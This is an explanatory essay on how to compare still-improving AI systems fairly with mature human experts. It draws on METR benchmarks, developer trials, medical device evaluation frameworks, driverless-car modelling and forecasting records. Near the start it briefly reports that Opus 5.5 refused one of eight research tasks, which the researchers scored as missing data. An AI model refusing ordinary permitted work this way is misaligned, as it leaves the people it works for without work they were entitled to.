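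Other choices favoured the AI. The experts couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments, as many researchers now would at work, and they had to leave the code to an agent. Leaving the code to an agent doesn't seem to hold back an AI, since Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.84 under that arrangement and 0.80 when it did its own coding. That comparison didn't test people, who may notice useful things when they handle the code and logs themselves.

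Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusal as missing data. Scoring both sides on the other seven tasks gives almost the same multiplier, 2.25. An employer who needed the eighth task done would count the refusal as a failure.

The biggest doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary research, where nobody supplies a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts' scores might also have fallen as much, since they never attempted the harder version. The one sign of better human judgement was that the strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

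None of the 540 submissions from 18 models contained a component that was new to the research literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either, so this comparison doesn't show that people are more inventive. Of the experts' submissions, 20% adjusted a known recipe, 72% combined published methods and 8% modified a published method.

The AI was much cheaper than the human experts. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run.

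People are ahead on a different test of research judgement, Anthropic's TASTE, which consists of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 picked the same proposal as experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agree with each other about 77% of the time. TASTE scores agreement with researchers, so a model would lose points for disagreeing with them even if it was right, whereas TasteVal scores answers against experimental results. TASTE also covers choosing a problem, which TasteVal leaves out.

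### Whose hours does a task take?

METR's best-known measure expresses an AI's ability as a length of time. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and times them. The length of each task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the method. METR then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve of roughly this form:

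P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon. The model succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*, so a one-hour horizon means a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person an hour. It doesn't mean that the model works for an hour, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

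The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3 in early 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that its updated set has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do.

The people METR timed were generally new to the code they worked on. METR tested how much this mattered on a few issues from its own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. A task that takes a contractor 50 minutes might take a maintainer between 3 and 10. The claim that a model can do 50-minute tasks therefore refers to tasks that take a newcomer 50 minutes, and readers who assume it refers to an experienced employee could greatly overestimate the model.

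The trend in the horizon is less vulnerable than its level. If maintainers were always ten times as fast, every *t* in the formula would be divided by ten, and so would the horizon *h*, but it would double just as often. The trend would change only if the maintainers' advantage were larger on long tasks than on short ones, and a handful of issues is too few to show whether it is.

Comparing a model with newcomers is reasonable in one respect, because both are seeing the code for the first time. A company deciding whether to hire a freelancer could use the result directly. But a company that wants to replace its maintainers needs to know how long they take on the same tasks, because their knowledge of the code is a large part of their maturity and the contractor baseline leaves it out.

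Other features of the timing affect the result in both directions. People had to finish within eight hours while models had no time limit, which helps the models. But METR's task lengths leave out people who gave up or ran out of time, so the length recorded for a hard task is based only on people who finished it fairly quickly. That makes the recorded length too short and understates the time horizon of a model that completes the task.

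### Passing the tests and passing review

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the main code. Benchmarks use automatic tests instead of a human reviewer. The widely used SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues from open-source projects and counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The models had passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%. The share that maintainers would have merged was 35 percentage points lower on average. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke other features or didn't fix the problem.

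Maintainers' judgments are imperfect, so METR also had them review 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the AI's acceptance rate by 0.68, which reduced the gap from 35 points to 24. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI code that passed the tests would not have been merged.

This comparison between AI and human programmers is still unfair, and METR doesn't claim otherwise. The human solutions were final versions, which the programmers could revise after reviewers commented. The models had one attempt and no feedback, so they look worse than they would in a normal exchange with a reviewer. METR gave the AI a smaller advantage by removing stray debugging files and asking maintainers not to object to missing tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the figures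 don't describe current systems.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, and such tests may fail a different solution that works just as well. This seemed to be rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed solutions that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found a valid solution for only one issue.

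### Trials with working programmers

METR's 2025 trial tested AI tools on ordinary work rather than benchmarks. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks done with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Dubach recounts that the developers nonetheless believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

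The trial is strong evidence about those developers at that time. Both conditions used real tasks, and random assignment kept the developers from giving the AI only the easy ones. But the two ways of working were at different stages of maturity. The developers had years of practice on their projects without AI, while more than half had never used Cursor, the AI code editor most of them used in the trial. METR (2025) worried that people would overgeneralise the result and conclude that AI tools aren't useful, particularly since its own research had found that AI could complete tasks that take people one to two hours.

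A follow-up began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the study had become difficult to run.

An increasing share of developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. One said they avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done unaided.

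Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on seven of ten equally long tasks and 50% on the other three. The average saving is 18.5%, but if developers withhold those three tasks from a trial, the trial finds 5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for this kind of selection. It estimates an overall speedup of 6% in the recorded data and about 20% under assumptions chosen to give a high answer. METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change, and that seems right.

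The recruitment trouble also shows that the established way of programming is changing. For a developer who uses AI every day, working without it is unfamiliar and artificial, as diagnosing without reference books was for the doctors in Microsoft's first test. Trials will increasingly compare working with AI to a way of working that participants have given up, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI.

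### What happened to output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer in June 2025. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

Not all of that increase is due to AI. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied the number of pull requests by 1.46. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so even this figure could partly reflect ambitious people using it more.

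He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target encourages people to improve the number without doing more work, for example by splitting one change into several. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI and took about nine months to double. Many developers in METR's 2025 trial were new to Cursor, so the trial would have measured them near the start of such an increase.

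The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But each developer's reversals went up by about 40%, and the share stayed down only because total output grew faster. This coarse measure might also miss slower damage, such as code that becomes difficult to maintain.

Much of the extra work fell to reviewers. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The extra output therefore depended partly on the reviewers, and the decline in human review was partly due to the company's decision to let automation take over some of the job.

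Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the process, at more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The cumulative effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, shrank at each stage on the way to finished software:

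| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

More new apps also appeared in most of the marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data fit both explanations and don't cover software that companies write for their own use.

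Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by bottlenecks. Code is useful only after somebody has reviewed, tested and released it, and AI has sped up those steps much less. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong this limit is:

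output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1 ÷ 0.25. When code and review are both 1, output is also 1. If code rises 180%, to 2.8, and review stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24. With unlimited code it would reach 1.26. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows that output can get nearly all of its possible gain long before code stops increasing.

### Why these results can all be true

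A slowdown on each task is compatible with a doubling of monthly output, because a developer can work on several tasks at once. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand, so a developer finishes four in an eight-hour day. With an AI agent, the same task takes 20% longer, or 2 hours 24 minutes, but needs the developer's attention for only 48 minutes. If the developer starts other tasks during the waits, they finish ten in a day, 2.5 times as many. Some developers in METR's follow-up did work on other things while an agent ran, and told METR that this made their time per task hard to report.

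That can't explain most of the 19% slowdown in early 2025, when agents that work unattended were much less common. A more likely reason is that METR's developers maintained large, established projects that they knew thoroughly. In the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer code but by only 12% in code from before 2022, and the smaller gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. An expert in an old codebase already knows where to make a change, and if an AI gets this wrong, correcting it can easily take more time than the AI saved in typing.

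The two output studies agree more closely than their headlines suggest. The study by He and colleagues found about twice as many pull requests per developer, and Demirer and colleagues' cumulative estimate was about 2.5 times as many. The 180% and 30% figures come from the steps before and after pull requests. None of these figures measures how much useful software people got for the money, which an employer would most want to know.

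They also don't show what AI would do alone. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, but its developers still chose the work and people reviewed most of the results. Programmers and AI produced the doubling together. The company also set no limit on spending for AI tools, and He and colleagues consider its gains closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

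## How should a system that is still improving be judged?

A system that is still improving needs several evaluations, each limited to what the system's maturity at the time can support, because a single verdict soon goes out of date. METR found that AI slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025, but its follow-up, which began that August, pointed towards a speedup.

Health economists faced this problem long before AI, in health technology assessment, where researchers advise a health system on whether to pay for a new treatment or device. They call it Buxton's law, which *Scenario drafting to anticipate future developments in technology assessment* gives as "It is always too early, until suddenly, it is too late". The law is named after Martin Buxton, who studied Britain's heart transplant programme in the 1980s.

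### Too early, then too late

An early trial tests a version that its developers will soon replace, and the people using it are usually beginners. A late trial may be impossible to run because it depends on equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which treatment is better. Once doctors believe that a new treatment works, few will agree to assign it at random.

Cook (2009), in *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis*, describes keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder as the classic case of late evaluation. Surgeons adopted it quickly and haphazardly, and randomised trials came only after much of the profession had made up its mind. Late evaluation can also prolong the use of an ineffective treatment. An operation to tie off an artery in the chest stayed popular until two small trials, some 20 years after its introduction, found it no better than placebo surgery.

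Waiting for better evidence has another drawback, which *Early Economic Evaluation Demonstrates That Noncomputerized Tomography Robotic-Assisted Surgery Is Cost-Effective* describes for knee replacement. Orthopaedic surgeons prefer results from five or even ten years after an operation, but by then the robots will probably have advanced.

With AI, the publication delay that Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured can have this effect on its own. For example, the 2026 *Science* study of emergency patients tested a model from 2024. Doctors change much less in two years than models do, so the delay usually understates the AI's current ability. Readers can't correct for this by adding a fixed amount to the AI's score, because improvement can be uneven. A newer version of the software in Sweden's mammography trial was better at flagging cancers that radiologists had found, but no better at flagging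 those that screening had missed.

### Learning curves

A learning curve is the improvement in performance that comes with experience. Cook distinguishes the improvement of a surgical technique across the profession from the improvement of each surgeon who learns it. Running a trial late avoids most of the problem of testing a technique that is still improving, but every surgeon new to the operation still has to learn it.

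This can distort a trial. Suppose 10% of patients have complications after an established operation. After a new operation, the rate is 20% among each surgeon's first ten patients and 8% among later patients.

| Operations per surgeon in the trial | Complications, new operation | Complications, old operation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 10% |
| 20 | 14% | 10% |
| 60 | 10% | 10% |
| 200 | 8.6% | 10% |

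A trial with 20 operations per surgeon would lead hospitals to reject an operation that is safer once surgeons have practised it. Still, the 14% is a real result for the patients involved. A surgeon who did only five of these operations a year would need 12 years to make up for the early complications, so a small hospital could reasonably refuse the new operation while a large one adopted it.

This dispute arose over D2, an operation for stomach cancer that removes more lymph nodes than a smaller alternative. When a randomised trial found more complications with D2, its defenders replied that the surgeons had still been learning. In a Dutch trial of D2, 37% of patients who had the operation had died of their cancer after 15 years, compared with 48% of those who had the smaller one. That supports the defenders on D2's long-term value, but it doesn't show that inexperience caused the early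 complications, because removing more tissue may itself be riskier.

Trial designers can reduce the problem by setting entry requirements for surgeons. One trial of keyhole hernia repair admitted only surgeons who had done ten such operations and then five more under supervision. Designers can also assign each patient to a surgeon who already specialises in the chosen operation, though the two groups of specialists may differ in general skill or in the quality of their hospitals. Both designs measure what trained surgeons achieve but not what their training required.

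People who use AI have learning curves too. The developers that He and colleagues studied needed about nine months with AI to double their output. Local conditions can slow their learning. *Quo Vadis HTA for Medical Devices in Central and Eastern Europe?* advises assessors in the region to expect worse results when a device is first introduced, partly because manufacturers offer less training in small markets.

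The incumbent also changes, usually more slowly. Radiologists get better scanners, and ordinary cars get automatic braking. Human skills can also decline, as they may among programmers who no longer work without AI.

### What each stage can claim

Surgeons and researchers who met in Oxford between 2007 and 2009 designed the IDEAL framework in response to Buxton's law. It is named for its stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. The table follows the updated framework in *No Surgical Innovation Without Evaluation* (Hirst, Philippou and colleagues, 2019), and its last column lists limits drawn from the design of each stage.

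| Stage | Usual study | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before IDEAL | Bench tests, simulations, animals | The device does what its designers intended | It helps patients |
| 1. Idea | One or a few patients | The procedure is possible | It is safe in general |
| 2a. Development | Tens of patients, a few surgeons | The procedure is stable enough for others to copy | It beats current practice |
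| 2b. Exploration | Often over 100 patients, several hospitals | How surgeons learn it, and whether a trial is feasible | A final verdict on which is better |
| 3. Assessment | Randomised trial where feasible | How it compares with current practice | It has no rare or late harms |
| 4. Long-term study | Registry of patients | Rare harms, late harms and changes in use | As clear a comparison as a randomised trial |

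Stage 2a normally has no comparison group, a sensible precaution against judging a prototype as if it were finished. Hirst and colleagues want the main trial to start soon after the procedure stabilises and before it is widely used.

The exploratory stage can also change which outcomes are worth testing. In a study of treatments for fibroids (growths in the womb) at 20 hospitals, complications and early recovery differed so much between treatments that a trial of those outcomes would have been pointless. Quality of life at six months was so similar that a trial would have needed an enormous number of patients to detect a difference. A trial was still worth running to test whether the fibroids came back.

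The AI counterpart to IDEAL is DECIDE-AI, which Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues set out in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022). It covers the first small studies in which an AI's advice affects real patients, after tests on stored data and before large trials. These correspond roughly to IDEAL's stages 2a and 2b. Researchers should report which version of the system they used, how they trained its users, what went wrong and what they changed. A comparison group is optional, because such studies are usually too small to show whether AI improves care. They can support a claim that the system is usable and apparently safe in that clinic and that a larger trial is worth running, but not that doctors do better with it.

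DECIDE-AI covers systems that assist clinicians rather than replace them, and following it guarantees only a clear report, not a good study.

Neither framework ensures that researchers follow it. *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation* (Richards, Cousins and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 48 surgical studies that used IDEAL and found one randomised trial and 36 case series, which only describe a run of patients. Researchers also label stages inconsistently. One study in *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation* counted a simulation as stage 1, its first three patients as stage 2a and the next 15 as stage 2b. Under IDEAL's definitions, each label was one step too high, which made the procedure look more mature than it was.

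A more basic difficulty is that operations eventually stop changing much, whereas developers may replace an AI model every few months. If the main trial has to wait for a stable version, it may never start.

### Trials that allow updates

Cook describes a possible solution, the tracker trial, which assigns patients at random from the beginning and lets the technology change during the trial. Researchers record each change and account for it in the analysis.

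Suppose three versions of an AI system succeed in 60%, 66% and 72% of cases during a trial, while usual care succeeds in 65% throughout. Each version treats 1,000 patients, while another 1,000 receive usual care over the same months. Across all three versions, the AI succeeds in 66% of cases, a lead of 1 point with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The newest version alone leads by 7 points, with a margin of about 4.1. Pooling the results would hide an improvement that matters to anyone buying the system now, but separating the versions makes each estimate less precise.

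Each version of the AI also needs its own comparison patients from the same period. If usual care improved during the trial, judging the newest version against the earliest comparison patients would overstate the AI's advantage.

In 2009 Cook knew of no complete tracker trial, although British trials of a new way to repair swollen arteries had used parts of the design. Britain's RECOVERY trial later added and dropped Covid-19 treatments as it ran, which shows that a large trial can change the treatments it tests without starting again. Software updates are harder to allow during a trial because a developer could time them to suit the results. Vasey and colleagues report that changes during a comparative trial are questionable unless the protocol provides for them, but that early studies can be more flexible if researchers report every change.

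### Choosing a comparison for a decision

Comparing an immature AI with mature human experts is right when someone has to choose between them now. A patient who needs a diagnosis tonight should compare today's AI with the doctors available tonight, even if the AI is a prototype, because its future improvement won't affect that diagnosis.

A research funder and a student choosing a profession that takes ten years to enter have to ask how good both AI and humans could become. Comparing next decade's AI with today's doctors would be a new maturity mismatch, because the doctors will have new tools too, probably including AI. A hospital signing a five-year contract for an AI system needs today's results and some idea of how updates will change them.

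England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to fund, has a process for such early decisions. According to *NICE's early value assessment*, a commentary by a group that prepares these assessments, the process can identify strong candidates and rule out poor ones, but can't give reliable estimates for borderline cases. Companies have an incentive to charge the most a buyer would accept, so every carefully priced product is a borderline case.

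### Releasing cars that are slightly better than people

The best-known argument for adopting AI early concerns driving. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled what would happen if driverless cars could be sold once they were 10% safer than the average driver. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios.

| | Release when 10% safer | Release when nearly perfect |
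|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| They cover 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, self-driving cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran, and in the short term in most of them.

A simplified formula shows where the gain comes from:

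lives saved per year = road deaths × share of miles × safety advantage

About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. At that rate, self-driving cars that covered 10% of miles and were 10% safer than human drivers would save 370 lives a year. Cars that covered 80% of miles and were 90% safer would save about 26,600, but only about 3,000 if they were still just 10% safer. Most of the benefit therefore depends on cars becoming much safer than the ones the policy would first allow on the road.

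The argument depends heavily on assuming that use brings improvement. This is plausible for driving, because more miles expose more rare situations, and a lesson from one car can reach the whole fleet, whereas one surgeon's experience stays mostly with that surgeon. But use brings improvement only if somebody records the failures, corrects the software and checks the correction. Mass use may not be necessary either. Waymo reached its low rate of injury crashes after driving less than 0.01% of the distance that Americans drive in a year. If a small fleet can learn that much, a stricter standard might delay release by much less than 20 years. However, Waymo's cars have learned in a few cities with little snow.

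A 10% advantage is also very hard to confirm. Let *N* be the number of deaths expected at the human rate. A fleet that is 10% safer has 0.9*N* deaths, and for 95% confidence the shortfall has to be larger than chance would easily produce:

0.1N > 1.645 × √(0.9N), so N > 243

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes about 22 billion miles, over 80 times Waymo's total. Using injury crashes instead takes only about 65 million miles at Waymo's human benchmark rate because they are more common, but fewer injuries don't guarantee fewer deaths. Kalra acknowledged in RAND's account that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

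Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the best threshold probably lay between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect. Something similar happened to Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding its robotaxis. The crash was not the only cause, since the regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a self-driving company and says this did not influence the report.

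### Have forecasters expected too much of AI?

Most recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

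| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| When AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026 |
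| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on the economy and employment by late 2026 | None (most forecasters) | None |

Forecasters made their largest errors on laboratory performance. They came much closer on how much people would use AI at work, and they were right about the wider economy. Todd's results are therefore good evidence against assuming that test scores will stall, but weaker evidence that AI will soon take over a profession.

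The misses also have a common cause. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and he had placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Because the misses all came from one trend continuing, they are closer to a single mistake than to many independent ones. Eighteen months is also a short test, and Todd scored some of his own informal predictions by judgement.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the opposite mistake in 2016 when he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would clearly outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about timing but not direction.

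That defence is partly right. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, AI working alone found about as many breast cancers as two radiologists. But commercial systems for detecting brain bleeds still lose accuracy in clinical use, and radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the result. If American hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, the supply of newly trained radiologists would have run out around 2021. Hinton's remark is famous because it failed, so it is weak evidence of how often such forecasts are wrong. But it shows that someone can be nearly right about what AI will do at a task and still give badly wrong advice about a profession.

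### When can someone say "it will soon be better"?

A rising score is not enough to judge a system that is still improving, because systems with different limits can show the same recent trend. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* describes the S-curve that technologies usually follow, improving exponentially for a time and then slowing as they meet limits.

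Suppose an AI system got 28% of cases wrong last year and gets 20% wrong now, while professionals get 12% wrong. Some of its errors may come from causes that a better model can't remove, such as the dark rooms that spoiled photographs in Thai eye clinics. If the other errors keep shrinking by the same proportion each year, any forecast of the system's error rate depends almost entirely on how many errors have such causes.

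| Errors a better model can't remove | Time until the AI matches the professionals |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 years |
| 10 points | 2.7 years |
| 13 points | Never |

Two measurements fit all three forecasts, so choosing among the forecasts requires finding out what caused the system's failures. Kwong and colleagues did this for their kidney model, traced most of its collapse in performance to a file format, and confirmed the repair on new patients. Their work justified expecting better results from the model, which a promise of a larger next version would not have done.

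Field results from several successive versions would be even stronger evidence, particularly alongside results for the incumbent over the same period. The claim also needs a date and a measure so that people can check it. A developer who says only that a system will "soon" beat doctors can repeat the claim every year, whatever the results. The JAMA essay on autonomous AI at least gives a date, 2030, for some clinical work.

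## What should a fair comparison protocol specify?

Before anyone sees the results, a fair comparison protocol specifies the claim, each side's stage of maturity and the test conditions. It should remove or report any difference between the people and the AI that could have produced the result even if the claim were false, though it can't make them alike in every respect, as the disputes over game matches showed.

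### Ten steps

Later steps depend on earlier ones. Nobody can choose the right human group, for example, before knowing what the claim is.

1. State the claim and the result that would count against it. "AI diagnoses better than doctors" could refer to general practitioners or hospital teams, and to rare puzzles or ordinary patients. Researchers who choose between these after seeing the scores can pick whichever version came out well.

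2. Name each side's stage. For the AI, this might be stored cases, a silent trial, supervised use or unsupervised use. For people, it might be a test or a working day. Without this information, readers may mistake a lab-to-field drop for a difference between AI and people.

3. Choose people who suit the claim, and report how many took part, what their qualifications were and how the researchers recruited them. The choice can decide the headline. *CMU Paper Reviewer*, a project on AI reviews of scientific papers, reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers and the lowest-rated one on 73.4%.

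4. Equalise preparation, tools, time and cost, or report how they differed. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares an AI with contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics and lists both sides' conditions in a table. The contestants had five hours for three tasks, while the AI gave one response per run. Five hours doesn't mean the same thing to a person and a program, so there may be no equal time limit, but readers can at least see the difference.

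5. Draw cases as they arise, by taking consecutive or random cases from the place where the system would work. The healthy patients, the easy cases and the blurred photographs all belong in the sample. A set that editors chose for its difficulty can hide false alarms, and a set of past human failures makes people look worse than they are.

6. Fix the versions. Record the exact model, its settings, the software around it and the tools people had. If any of these changes during the test, analyse the periods separately. Otherwise the average may describe a system that nobody ever used.

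7. Score blind, so that graders can't favour their own side. Graders may still guess from the style, so ask them afterwards which answers they thought came from the AI. If an AI does the grading, use one from a different developer and check it against human experts, because automated graders can recognise models from their own family and score them more generously.

8. Count failures and hidden human help. Refusals, crashes and unusable inputs are part of the AI's result, and people who give up are part of the human one. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, compares each human attempt with the average of three successful builds by the AI. If other builds failed, that average overstates what a customer would get from a single try. Where staff correct or rescue a system, the result belongs to the system and the staff together.

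9. Report uncertainty from the choice of cases, the choice of people and the variation between repeated runs of the AI. This prevents a lucky sample from passing as a victory.

10. Limit the conclusion to the stage tested. "Version 3 found more bleeds than five radiologists did on stored scans from two hospitals" is a useful laboratory result. If the headline drops the version, the scans and the hospitals, the same result becomes an unsupported claim about medical care.

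### When the stages don't match

Often the AI has only a laboratory score and people have only a field record. The best solution is to measure both in both settings, which shows the gap between them in each setting and how far each one's performance drops from the laboratory to the field. Unannounced actors can measure doctors' field performance, as they did in the Chinese clinics. A silent trial can measure the AI's without putting patients at risk.

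If that is impossible, researchers can put bounds on the missing drop. Take the invented figures used earlier, with an AI that gets 90% right in the laboratory and professionals who get 76% right in the field:

field gap = 90 − AI's drop − 76 = 14 − AI's drop

The AI stays ahead in the field only if it loses less than 14 points. If similar systems have lost between 3 and 8 points, its lead would be between 6 and 11 points. If they have lost between 5 and 15, the AI could be between 9 points ahead and 1 point behind, so the comparison should not name a winner.

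The bounds are only as reliable as the evidence about similar systems. No average of other systems' performance drops would have predicted the file-format fault that ruined the kidney model's first silent trial.

### How the costs of errors can change the winner

Accuracy alone can't settle a comparison when one kind of error is worse than another. *Human Versus Machine* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2021) examines how medical studies handle this problem. A model gives each patient a score, and developers choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms, so the model has a curve of possible results. A doctor usually works at a single point on such a curve, set by training and experience.

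Many studies compare the model's ROC curve with the doctors' average sensitivity and specificity, which is unfair to the doctors. In an invented example by Merry and colleagues, Specialist A detects diabetic eye disease with a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 73%, and Specialist C with 75% and 92%. The average of the two is 82% and 82.5%, which is worse on both measures than Specialist B's 83% and 85%. A model could beat the average even if, at every threshold, at least one specialist did better than the model.

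Comparing the areas under entire ROC curves also puts doctors at a disadvantage, because they supply few or no points at extreme settings that would be useless in practice. Comparing doctors and AI at the same sensitivity is better, but the sensitivity researchers choose can affect which comes out ahead.

Merry and colleagues recommend showing who does best at each combination of error costs and disease frequency. The quantity to minimise is:

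total cost = missed cases × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

The table applies this to two contestants from their example, assuming a missed case is five times as bad as a false alarm. Model A has a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 60%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Model A | Specialist C |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, 17.7% have the disease: missed cases | 12 | 44 |
| Screening: false alarms | 329 | 66 |
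| Screening: total cost | about 390 | about 290 |
| Referral clinic, 41% have the disease: missed cases | 29 | 103 |
| Referral clinic: false alarms | 236 | 47 |
| Referral clinic: total cost | about 380 | about 560 |

The specialist does better than the model in screening but worse in the clinic, although both are the same in each setting. In screening, the model would do better only if a missed case were more than about 8 times as bad as a false alarm, while in the clinic 2.6 times would be enough. A protocol therefore needs to state in its first step how common the condition is expected to be and how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, preferably after asking patients how bad they consider each error.

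These totals lead to different conclusions from those Merry and colleagues drew from their example, because their calculation inverts the ratio of healthy to sick patients. This mistake affects their example but not their method. They pick Model A for screening when both types of error count equally, but even at its best threshold for that case, Model A makes about 340 errors per 1,000 patients, compared with 110 for Specialist C.

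The method is also biased, because it compares the model with whichever of 15 specialists did best at each setting, and the best result will partly reflect luck. Merry and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't dealt with this kind of random variation.

### How many cases, and how many people?

Giving both sides the same cases makes a comparison more precise, because a hard case then counts against both. In an invented example, an AI and a group of professionals answer the same 400 cases. Both are right on 268, only the AI is right on 52, only the professionals are right on 36, and neither is right on 44. The AI scores 80% and the professionals 76%.

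The cases on which they agree don't affect the gap:

gap = (52 − 36) ÷ 400 = 4 points

standard error = √(52 + 36 − (52 − 36)² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 = 2.34 points

95% interval = 4 ± 1.96 × 2.34 = −0.6 to 8.6 points

The AI is probably ahead, but the interval includes a small human lead. If each side had answered a different set of 400 cases, the same scores would have given a wider interval, from −1.7 to 9.7.

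Researchers can work out in advance how many cases they need. The two sides disagree on 22% of cases here. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points, they would need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.22 − 0.04²) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 1,070 cases

The calculation so far applies only to the professionals who took part. But most claims are about a whole profession, and a different group of professionals would have scored differently. Suppose true accuracy varies among professionals with a standard deviation of 6 points, and each participant answered an equal share of the 400 cases.

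| What the claim covers | 95% interval for the AI's lead |
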